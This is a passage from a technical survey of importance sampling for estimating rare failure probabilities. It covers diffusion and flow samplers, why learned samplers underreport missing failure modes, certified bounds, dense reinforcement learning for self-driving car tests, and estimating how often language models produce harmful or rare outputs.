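Diffusion models can generate a whole sequence of disturbances at once. They are trained to remove increasing amounts of random noise from real sequences step by step, and can then turn pure noise into a new sequence. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, called DiFS, to produce sequences that bring a system within a requested distance of failure. Each round simulates new sequences, tightens the distance threshold to a low quantile of the resulting distances, and retrains the model on all stored sequences that meet the previous threshold.

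DiFS generates failures but does not estimate their probability. Computing an importance weight requires the density of the generated sequence. A flow provides this density directly, but a diffusion model can reach the same sequence through many different paths of intermediate noise, so its density is much harder to compute.

The researchers therefore compared the generated failures with 1,000 real ones from plain simulation. Coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated failure nearby. For a lunar lander that missed its landing pad with probability $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$, collecting the real failures took two billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

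| | Lander: coverage | Lander: runs that fail | F-16: coverage | F-16: runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 0.88 | 67% | 0.98 | 69% |
| Cross-entropy, two proposals | – | 0% | 0.34 | 42% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.03 | 91% | 0.002 | 41% |

Adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure, made the lander fail most often but covered only 3% of the real failures.

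Two papers from 2025 used diffusion models to find driving failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports a coverage of 0.80 and a density of 0.89, compared with a density of 0.64 for cross-entropy. Density measures how closely generated failures cluster around real ones. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, a single model missed collisions with cars coming from some of the roads at an intersection because its training data was unbalanced. The researchers then trained a separate model for each scenario.

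Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck system by adding noise to its perception of a car cutting into its lane. Plain simulation found no collision in 2,000 runs, which puts the collision probability under the assumed noise below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and DiFS in 3.1%, but neither percentage is an estimate of that probability. The DiFS collisions were more varied and came from noise that was much more plausible.

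### Flow models that estimate a probability

Unlike a diffusion model, a normalizing flow can easily serve as a proposal in ordinary importance sampling. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) takes a trained flow and changes the distribution of its random input vector. If the flow represents the nominal distribution, the importance weight is the ratio of the input vector's old density to its new one.

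Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several proposals that share one flow but start from different normal distributions. Their method, FAMIS, minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and reverse divergences. The forward divergence, which helps to discover failure modes, has half the weight at first and a tenth at the end. The reverse divergence refines the fit around modes already found. A separate term pushes the proposals apart so they don't all settle on the same mode. After training, the tester freezes the proposals and draws new samples for the estimate.

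For a problem with 100 random inputs and a failure probability of $3.43 \times 10^{-7}$, the estimates had a relative error of about 6%. Training took 70,000 evaluations of the system, and the final estimate took another 2,000. Plain simulation would need about 800 million for the same accuracy. With 300 inputs, the error rose to about 13%.

Adding proposals can reduce the error more than adding samples. One test event had four separate failure regions and a probability of $1.08 \times 10^{-5}$. With 100 samples per training round, the relative error was 49% with two proposals and 2% with four. With two proposals and 1,000 samples per round, it was still 38%. Helal and Elvira find that the number of proposals is easy to choose when the number of failure modes is known, but for a new agent the number of modes is usually unknown. Their method also treats the random inputs as one fixed list,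 so nobody has yet shown that it works for an agent whose disturbances depend on the state at each step.

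## How a learned sampler can report too low a probability, and what guards against it

A sampler that misses a failure mode usually gives an estimate that looks precise. Suppose an agent fails in two ways, with probabilities $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$, so $\mu = 10^{-6}$. The sampler has learned the first mode perfectly but produces the second only once in $10^{12}$ runs. Nearly every run then has weight $7 \times 10^{-7}$. A tester who simulates 10,000 runs will almost certainly report $7 \times 10^{-7}$, with an error bar of zero.

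The estimate is still unbiased, but that doesn't help in a single experiment. A run from the second mode has weight $3 \times 10^{-7}/10^{-12} = 300{,}000$, so one such run among the 10,000 would raise the estimate to about 30, even though a probability can't exceed 1. This happens in about one experiment in 100 million. Averaged over all experiments, it adds exactly the missing $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

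Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that the underestimate in the earlier two-tailed example is systematic. In their version, a run has one standard normal input $X$ and fails if $X \ge \gamma$ or $X \le -k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3. The proposal moves the mean of $X$ to $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate stays close to the probability of the upper tail alone and the relative error calculated from the sample stays moderate.

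For $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.9$, the failure probability is $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$, most of it in the lower tail. The proposal reaches that tail about once in 70 trillion runs. With 10,000 runs, a tester would report a probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a relative error of about 2%, although the true probability is about six times higher.

Arief and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and probabilities as small as about $10^{-24}$. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution found only one of the regions, and its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Estimates from multilevel splitting were 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two normal distributions did well.

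### How many runs an imperfect sampler needs

When runs are long, a sampler can reach every failure mode and still give a low estimate. As before, let $L(x) = q^*(x)/q(x)$, which equals $w(x)f(x)/\mu$. The estimate divided by the true probability is the average of $L$ over the simulated runs. Its expected value is 1, but if rare runs with huge values of $L$ contribute most of that expected value, the average over a typical set of runs is much less than 1.

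Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of runs needed is roughly $e^D$, where $D = D(q^*\Vert q)$ is the forward divergence. Write $P^*$ for probabilities under the ideal law. With more runs than that, $N = e^{D+t}$, the average relative error is limited:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left|\frac{\hat\mu_q}{\mu} - 1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P^*\!\left(\log L > D + t/2\right)}.$$

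With fewer, $N = e^{D-t}$, the estimate is probably too low:

$$P_q\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_q}{\mu} \ge 1-\delta\right) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P^*\!\left(\log L \le D - t/2\right)}{1-\delta}.$$

To prove the second bound, let $A = e^{D-t/2}$. Since $L$ averages 1 under $q$, a run has $L > A$ with probability at most $1/A$, so the probability that any of the $N$ runs does is at most $N/A = e^{-t/2}$. If none does, the estimate consists only of runs with $L \le A$. On average these contribute the fraction $P^*(L \le A)$ of the true probability, so their total is seldom much larger than that.

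The two bounds are informative when $\log L$ stays close to its average $D$. Even without that condition, the variance has a lower bound, because it is determined by the average of $L$ under the ideal law, and Jensen's inequality makes that average at least $e^D$. In *Nonasymptotic bounds for suboptimal importance sampling*, Hartmann and Richter (2021) bound the relative error from below and above in terms of the proposal's distance from the ideal. They warn that importance sampling can be fragile in high dimensions and concentrate on diffusions, where a run is a whole path.

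Small errors at each step can add up to a large $D$. As an idealized example, suppose each of $T$ disturbances is normal with standard deviation 1 under the ideal law, and the learned sampler gets every mean wrong by 0.2. Each step adds $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ to the divergence and multiplies the second moment by $e^{0.04}$.

| Steps $T$ | Divergence $D$ | $e^D$ | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
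| 50 | 1 | 2.7 | 640 |
| 200 | 4 | 55 | 298,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | $4.9 \times 10^8$ | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ |

For $T = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 runs, the threshold argument implies that the estimate has at most about a 10% chance of reaching half the true probability and at most about a 30% chance of reaching a tenth of it.

The last column is much larger than $e^D$ because a few extremely rare runs dominate the variance. An estimate can be close to the truth with high probability while its variance is still large. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as the problem changes and $N$ grows, the ratio $\hat\mu_q/\mu$ converges to 1 if and only if $L(x)/N$ tends to 0 for a run $x$ drawn from the ideal law. This means a typical true failure must make up a negligible share of the estimate. In the example with two modes, 30% of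 true failures have $L = 3 \times 10^{11}$, so $N$ must be far larger than that.

The same paper proves that producing many failures is necessary but not sufficient. It also shows that the variance can be a misleading guide to how many runs are needed. Suppose failure means that a normally distributed input exceeds $\alpha$, and the proposal is the normal distribution with the smallest forward divergence, the one cross-entropy aims for. As $\alpha$ grows, $D$ approaches only 0.42, so the number of runs needed hardly depends on how rare the failure is. Yet the variance is infinite for every $\alpha \ge 0$, because the proposal is so narrow that failures far above $\alpha$ get very large weights. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to work.

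One published illustration of the $e^D$ rule is wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, estimated with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. They say this takes about $10^{28}$ runs. The probability is $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$ and $e^D$ is about 5, so about 510 runs give a relative error of 10%.

### Why the usual diagnostics look healthy

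Testers often judge a sample by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i f_i\right)^2}{\sum_i (w_i f_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) gives the same information as the sample variance, since the reported relative error is $\sqrt{1/\mathrm{ESS} - 1/N}$. The ratio $N/\mathrm{ESS}$ estimates the average of $L$ under the ideal law. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this average to the chi-square divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. But the ESS reflects only the failures in the sample. In the example with two modes, all 10,000 weights are equal, so the ESS is 10,000, the highest possible value.

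The ESS is also never below 1, so the reported relative error never exceeds 1, or 100%. For the 1,000-step sampler above, the true relative error with 10,000 runs is about five million. A few runs would probably dominate that sample, so the tester would at least have a low ESS as a warning.

Long runs can also produce a perfect ESS when the estimate is far too low. Suppose that at each of 100 steps, the ideal law chooses a certain disturbance 1% of the time, while the learned sampler chooses it once in a million times and otherwise matches the ideal law. In 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that this disturbance never occurs. If it never occurs, every run has $L = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the estimate is 63% too low, the sample variance is zero and the ESS is 1,000. The true relative variance is about $10^{200}$. Cross-entropy may have underestimated the tandem queue's overflow probability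 at $N = 50$ because it similarly concentrated on too few routes.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result against using the sample variance to decide when to stop sampling. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have dropped below the tolerance. A reliable test would need more runs on harder problems. The result is mainly of conceptual value, because the number of runs is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1 and the theorem covers the absolute variance, not versions divided by the estimate.

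They suggest a different check, the largest single weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. They prove that this share must be small when the estimate is accurate. They also argue that it usually stays large when $N$ is well below $e^D$, so it should detect the smooth mismatch in the table. But they give a counterexample in which the proposal chooses evenly among $M$ points, while the target law puts just over half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until the sampler hits that one point, all weights are equal, so the check passes even though the estimate is about half the true value. A sampler that misses a failure mode can pass the check in the same way.

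### Mixing in the nominal law

If no check on the sample can reveal a missing mode, the tester can at least limit the damage. Before each run, the tester uses the nominal law with probability $\epsilon$ and the learned proposal otherwise, and keeps to that choice for the whole run. The weight is then

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\epsilon\,p(x) + (1-\epsilon)\,q(x)} \le \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

The average weight of a failing run, $\bar w$, is therefore also at most $1/\epsilon$, so the tester needs at most about $1/\epsilon$ times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. This bound holds for any learned proposal, wherever the failures lie.

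This guarantee is weak for rare failures, however. In the two-mode example, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100,000 runs, about 10,000 runs follow the nominal law, and the chance that any of them fails in the second mode is 0.3%. The tester will almost certainly report $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and a relative error of about 0.1%. If a run does fail in the second mode, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about $10^{-4}$, 100 times too high. A 95% chance of seeing that mode requires 100 million runs, ten times as many as plain simulation needs.

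Mixing at every step is much less effective than mixing whole runs. If each disturbance comes from the nominal law with probability $\epsilon$, the importance weight is capped at $1/\epsilon$ per step, or $(1/\epsilon)^T$ for a run of $T$ steps. For 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the cap is $10^{20}$, and the chance that every disturbance in a run comes from the nominal component is $10^{-20}$. Even whole-run mixing has a drawback when the other proposals already cover the failures, and it did not help overall in the pendulum tests.

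### Weights for states instead of whole runs

Another way to deal with long products is to avoid them. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, estimate the fraction of time a tandem queue holds at least $\gamma$ customers in the long run, which is a different quantity from the chance that one run fails. They simulate a busier but stable queue and weight each visited state by

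$$\rho(s) = \frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ and $\tilde d(s)$ are the long-run shares of time that the original and the busier queue spend in state $s$. Two histories that lead to the same state now get the same weight, so mismatches along the way cannot multiply.

Since these shares are usually unknown, a neural network learns $\rho$. In the long run, the flow into every state has to balance. For a state $s$ drawn from the busier queue and its next state $s'$, this means that

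$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[g(s')\left(\rho(s)\,\frac{p(s,s')}{q(s,s')} - \rho(s')\right)\right] = 0$$

for every test function $g$. Training reduces the largest violation over a chosen family of test functions. Only one-step ratios appear, as in a temporal-difference update.

The table shows relative errors over 500 repetitions, each with 100,000 simulated steps. The ranges cover three choices of busier queue.

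| Customers | True probability | Learned state weights | Exact state weights | Run weights, fixed swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $4.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | 19–33% | 15–17% | 57% |
| 18 | $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 23–31% | 16–20% | 186% |
| 20 | $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 45–47% | 17–26% | 324% |

The fixed swap is a weak opponent on such queues, and the comparison leaves out the state-dependent tilts of Dupuis and colleagues.

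The estimate converges to the true value when the state weights are exact, but there is no bound on the error when they are learned, and the result then depends heavily on the test functions. Zhao and Chen built these from four standard kernels, functions that measure how similar two states are. Every combination without the linear kernel failed to learn the right weights, and the linear kernel alone gave a relative error of 568% at 20 customers. The method also assumes that the busier system visits all the important failure states. If it hardly ever enters some of them, the network has no data to learn their weights from.

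### Upper bounds that hold wherever the failures are

A tester who cannot rule out a missing mode can report an upper bound that allows for one. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine whole-run mixing with an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds an average using the sample variance and the largest possible value. In their setting the random input is the starting condition of a run. With $W = 1/\epsilon$ as the cap on the weights and $\hat V$ as the sample variance of $wf$, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\beta$:

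$$\mu \le \hat\mu_q + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

(The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but the end of the proof has the correct formula.)

The bound requires independent runs from a fixed proposal but no assumptions about where failures occur. In a test with one car braking behind another, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with roughly $1/\sqrt N$ for a standard bound from plain simulation.

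This advantage disappears when failures are very rare. For the two modes with $\epsilon = 0.1$, 100,000 runs and 95% confidence, the last term alone is $8.6 \times 10^{-4}$, so the bound is correct but about 860 times the true probability. Since $W$ is never below 1, the bound is always at least about $8.6/N$, compared with $3/N$ for plain runs without a failure.

A better inequality could not remove this limit entirely. The weights of all runs, safe ones included, average 1, so there are always some runs that are no more likely under the proposal than under the nominal law. A failure mode with probability $1/N$ could consist of such runs, and $N$ draws from the proposal would then miss it more than a third of the time. To certify a probability far below $1/N$, a tester has to assume something about where failures can occur.

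### Searching for every mode

A mixture of proposals works well if it has one near each failure mode. Arief and colleagues make "near" precise for normal inputs with what they call dominating points. Take a vector $x$ of independent standard normal inputs. A set of failing points is dominating if every failing $x$ satisfies $a \cdot (x - a) \ge 0$ for at least one $a$ in the set. Geometrically, $x$ lies beyond the plane through $a$ that faces the origin. Under a normal proposal centred on $a$, its weight is

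$$w(x) = e^{-a\cdot x + |a|^2/2} \le e^{-|a|^2/2}.$$

If the runs are split equally among $J$ such proposals, the weight is at most $J$ times this. In the example with $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.9$, the dominating points are 4 and $-3.6$. Failures in the lower tail have weights above $10^9$ under the single proposal and below 0.004 when half the runs use a proposal centred on $-3.6$. Arief and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed grows only polynomially in $\log(1/\mu)$ when the mixture covers every dominating point. If the mixture misses even one, the relative error can be arbitrarily large.

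Hult and Nyquist (2012), in *Large Deviations for Weighted Empirical Measures Arising in Importance Sampling*, propose that a sampler should do equally well on every part of the failure region that is not too small. This standard would expose gaps in a sampler's coverage, but a tester can apply it only to parts already known, so the tester still has to find the modes.

Some recent methods search more widely at the start. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) introduces Safe-ICE, which begins with about 20 proposals and removes the redundant ones. It also adds a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme inputs more often than a normal distribution, and gradually reduces its share. In the paper's experiments, Safe-ICE was more accurate and stable than the version of the cross-entropy method it builds on.

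Safe-ICE relies on a score that shows how close each run came to failing, and it is not guaranteed to find every mode. Its rule for removing proposals can make it more likely to miss one. If a proposal's samples have almost no weight in the current round, its share shrinks, and the penalty on small shares then helps to eliminate it. If that proposal was the only one near a mode that has not yet appeared, the sampler becomes less likely to find the mode, while the heavy-tailed share is also falling.

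Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, prove that their sampler eventually explores everywhere. A Gaussian process predicts the chance of failure for each input. The sampler favours inputs that are likely to cause failure or whose outcome is still uncertain, and it also mixes in the nominal law. On a bounded input space and under mild conditions, the sampler converges to the ideal law, and Renganathan and Booth conclude that it won't miss any failure region.

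The guarantee holds only in the limit, but the method is meant for budgets of hundreds of simulations. With so few, the samples drawn from the nominal distribution will almost certainly miss a mode with probability $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The sampler must then rely on the Gaussian process, which can direct it to an isolated region only if the score changes smoothly enough or the model remains uncertain there.

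### Certified bounds from a known shape

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), developed by Arief and colleagues, replaces the search for modes with an assumption about the failure region's shape that they call orthogonal monotonicity. It assumes that all inputs are non-negative in the region of interest and that if a run fails, any run whose inputs are all at least as large fails too. For example, if a car crashes when the vehicle ahead brakes moderately, it must also crash when that vehicle brakes harder.

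Under this assumption, one safe run proves that many others are safe. If input $x$ is safe, so is every input in the box between $x$ and the origin. The method uses this in two stages:

1. Simulate inputs with any rare-event method and label each as safe or failing. Train a neural network to separate the two groups, then adjust its threshold until everything it calls safe lies inside the boxes of proven safe inputs. The region it calls failing then contains every true failure.
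2. Find all the dominating points of this larger region by solving a series of optimization problems. Sample from the matching mixture and estimate the probability of the larger region.

The second stage needs no simulator, because the network determines which inputs count as failures. The result is at least $\mu$ on average, and Arief and colleagues prove that it is unlikely to fall noticeably below $\mu$, even with few samples in the second stage. The bound still holds if the network is poor, but it is looser. In the two-dimensional test, the first stage used samples from the single-normal cross-entropy method, which had missed half the probability, and the upper bound was still valid in every setting.

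The network keeps the number of proposals manageable. Using the boxes directly is also valid, but their jagged boundary has many corners, each of which can add a dominating point. In a test where one car followed another for 60 seconds, with the leading car's acceleration set by 15 normally distributed inputs, the boxes produced 5,644 dominating points in one setting and the network produced 42. Arief and colleagues report that about 1,000 runs would then be enough to check whether the crash rate is below $10^{-8}$. This would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The true crash rate is unknown, because plain simulation produced no crashes.

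The certificate depends on monotonicity, on finding every dominating point, and on an input distribution that the theory covers. The last condition is the easiest to relax. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief and Bai, 2021) presents a later version of the framework, and its appendix works through an example with a gamma-distributed input.

Monotonicity is harder to justify for a trained agent. Arief and colleagues describe the car-following problem only as close to monotone, so the proof does not strictly apply to the bounds for that problem. For example, a car whose emergency system reacts only to hard braking ahead may stop safely behind a car that brakes hard but crash into one that brakes moderately. The safe run would then place moderate braking inside the box of inputs treated as proven safe, and the upper bound could leave out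 those crashes.

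## Use on self-driving cars and language models, 2021 to 2026

The driving tests described so far involve only a few cars. From 2021, a group at the University of Michigan applied importance sampling to whole stretches of simulated traffic and then to a real car on a test track. Researchers have since used the same mathematics to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer.

### Altering one driver at a time

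Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, tested a car in simulated highway traffic. Every second, each surrounding vehicle either changes lanes to the left or right or accelerates at one of 31 levels, which makes 33 possible manoeuvres. Under the nominal law, each manoeuvre is as frequent as it was among real drivers in Michigan in similar situations.

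The sampler leaves almost all of this traffic unchanged. For each nearby vehicle and each manoeuvre $a$, it computes

$$V(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the estimated probability that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the tested car. It then picks the vehicle with the largest total, $C(s) = \sum_a V(a \mid s)$, and draws that vehicle's manoeuvre from

$$q(a \mid s) = \epsilon\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{V(a \mid s)}{C(s)}.$$

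All the other vehicles follow the nominal law. If no vehicle poses a risk, the sampler changes nothing.

The second term is the value-proportional rule from the one-step problem, and the first mixes in the nominal law in case $Q$ is wrong. The tested car's software is a black box, so the researchers compute $Q$ for a surrogate, a simple driver model that stands in for the car, and $Q$ is often wrong as a result.

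The weight of a run is the product of $\pi/q$ over the altered manoeuvres only. The sampler altered about six manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made near the car. One test covers 400 metres, so a typical weight has one or two factors and mismatches have little chance to compound. Feng and colleagues prove that the variance depends on the altered manoeuvres and on how much the rest of the traffic affects the outcome, regardless of the number of vehicles. The proof assumes that the altered manoeuvres are independent of the others, which is not true in real traffic because the choice of vehicle depends on what every other driver has just done.

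The researchers stopped each estimate when its 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% of the estimate to either side. Plain simulation needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision. For a car built from standard driver models, their method took 87,400 tests, compared with 43.9 million for plain simulation, or about 500 times fewer. For a car trained by reinforcement learning, it took 23,200 instead of 141 million, or about 6,000 times fewer.

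These ratios are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the second experiment ten times with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the runs took only 2,270 tests on average. One likely reason for the difference is that the stopping rule uses the sample variance, which tends to be too low until a crash with a large weight occurs.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In the 2021 sampler, a fixed formula sets how strongly to intervene. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced this formula with a trained neural network. The older calculation still picks the vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre. The network outputs only the probability that the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre, and the other manoeuvres keep their nominal proportions relative to one another.

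Training aims directly at low variance. Let $q_\theta$ be the sampler being trained and $b$ a separate, fixed sampler that generates the training runs. Each run earns the reward

$$r(x) = -f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}.$$

Averaging over runs from $b$ cancels one factor of $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[r] = -\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)^2}{q_\theta(x)} = -\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[w^2 f].$$

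The right-hand side is the negative of the second moment of the estimate, so the sampler with the highest average reward has the lowest variance. The researchers rescale the reward and clip it to between $-100$ and $100$. Clipping reduces how much crashes with very large weights influence training, but it cannot bias the final estimate, which uses the exact weights.

If $q_\theta$ generated its own training runs, it could raise its reward by avoiding crashes with large weights, when it should produce more of them. The fixed sampler $b$ prevents this error because it determines which crashes occur, so $q_\theta$ can raise its reward only by making those crashes more likely. The theoretically best $b$ is proportional to $q^*(x)^2/q_\theta(x)$, which concentrates on crashes that the current sampler undersamples. This $b$ is unknown in practice, and Feng and colleagues instead gave the dangerous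 manoeuvre a probability of 1% throughout training. This worked in their experiment, while a sampler trained on its own runs underestimated the crash rate.

The word "dense" refers to the choice of training data. In most states no nearby manoeuvre affects the chance of a crash. If $Q(s,a)$ has the same value $v(s)$ for every manoeuvre, the state's average contribution to the policy gradient is

$$\sum_a \nabla q_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) = v(s)\,\nabla \sum_a q_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

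because the probabilities always sum to one. Such a state adds only noise, so the algorithm skips it and links the states on either side as if they were consecutive. The gradient stays correct on average. If the noise is about equally large at every step, its variance falls in proportion to the share of steps that remain. In a related task, where the aim was simply to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on all the steps made no progress on that task.

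In practice, the algorithm identifies critical states using a rough upper estimate of the crash risk over a short horizon, such as the next second. This method can miss a state where a manoeuvre sets up a later crash. Vehicles in that state then follow the nominal law with weight 1, which makes the sampler less efficient but keeps the estimate of the crash probability unbiased.

### The measured speed-up

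The table shows the number of tests needed to meet the same 30% standard.

| Setting | Plain tests | Tests with the learned sampler | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 4 km, two lanes | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
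| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These figures exclude the computation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. The reduction stays large even on 25-kilometre trips because more than 99% of the steps have an importance weight of 1.

The best check of the learned sampler is on the 400-metre highway, where Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain tests. The two methods' estimates agreed on a crash probability of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per test. At that rate, the plain tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the plain estimate has a relative error of about 16%. The researchers' comparison of crash types and collision speeds uses the same few crashes. With the learned sampler, 0.32% of tests ended in a crash, so the 91,000 tests in the table contain about 290 crashes. Because their weights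 are uneven, these crashes are only as informative as 30 plain ones.

In the track tests, a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on an empty track and reacted to simulated vehicles. The figure of 25 million laps must have been calculated from the estimated crash rate, since nobody could drive that many. If the estimate is too low, the calculated number of plain tests is too high, and the method looks faster than it is.

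The track experiments used simpler driver models because the researchers expected to need around 10,000 laps with the full traffic model. The car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so the tests did not measure how well it detects other vehicles with its own sensors. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments.

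### The model of other drivers

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because its expected value equals that of plain simulation with the same traffic model. Importance sampling cannot correct errors in that model. If a certain crash requires two unusual manoeuvres, and the model makes each half as likely as it is on real roads, the estimated probability of that crash will be a quarter of the true value, no matter how many tests the researchers run.

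Rare manoeuvres are the hardest to model because even large datasets contain few of them. The 2021 traffic model used 186 million data points from highway driving in dry weather and daylight, but these included only about 14,000 lane changes. A manoeuvre that never appears in the data gets a nominal probability of 0, so no sampler based on the model will produce it. Seeing no events in $N$ trials is compatible with a rate of up to $3/N$, so a type of lane change missing from the data could still make up as many as one in 4,700 real lane changes. The model also assumes that drivers choose their manoeuvres independently within each second.

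In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) compared simulated crashes with real ones at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict the movements of all vehicles. The crash rate was $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ per kilometre in about 15,000 hours of simulation, compared with an observed rate of $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$.

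This close match is weak evidence of realism because Yan and colleagues tuned the model to reproduce it. When the network predicts a conflict between vehicles, a second component usually corrects their paths, but with some probability it lets the conflict happen. They set that probability to fit the observed crash rate and mix of crash types. The distributions of near-miss distances and of time gaps between vehicles crossing the same spot are better tests, and they also matched the real data closely.

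The comparison was possible because the roundabout has one of the highest crash rates in Michigan. An ordinary road may have too few crashes to tune or check a model. The data also describe how people drive around other human drivers, and Yan and colleagues note that people may behave differently around a self-driving car.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, so generating text is a Markov decision process. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state is the same text with $a$ added. The action fixes the next state completely, so the zero-variance formula applies exactly:

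$$q^*(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{v(sa)}{v(s)}.$$

Here $sa$ is the text with the new token added and $v$ is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Once the answer is finished, $v$ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. A tester with access to the language model can compute every $p(a \mid s)$, whereas someone building a traffic model has to estimate how drivers behave. As in other large problems, the difficulty is that $v$ is unknown.

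Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses a learned approximation $\psi$ of $v$, called a twist function. The tester keeps a set of partial answers, extends each by one token drawn from a proposal $q$, and gives it the weight

$$\frac{p(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)}\cdot\frac{\psi(sa)}{\psi(s)}.$$

The tester then copies the answers with large weights and drops those with small ones, as in multilevel splitting. The estimate is $\psi(s_0)$ times the product of the average weights at each step. If $\psi$ equals $v$ and $q$ equals $q^*$, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly $v(s_0)$. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al., 2024) applies this method to language models.

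The formula for $q^*$ covers only the randomness in the answer to a given prompt. Prompts also vary, and a model may answer one safely but fail on another. If $D(c)$ is the probability of prompt $c$ and $v(c)$ is the probability of a harmful answer to it, the overall failure probability is $\sum_c D(c)\,v(c)$. Most experiments have studied only one of these two factors.

### Rare prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random prompt makes a language model output a particular token, for probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so the prompt is the only source of randomness.

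"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches to estimating how often a model will produce a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token and weights them by their probability under the prompt distribution. The other approach extrapolates from activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), the main method of this kind, splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so 1,000 real activations give a million artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token.

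On two small models, with eight kinds of prompt, a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 4 to 6 with importance sampling and 7 to 9 with QLD. Always guessing the same probability gave a factor of about 13. (These factors are converted from the published squared errors, which are in natural logarithms.) No method was best for every kind of prompt. Before measuring the errors, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice, so the raw estimates were probably worse.

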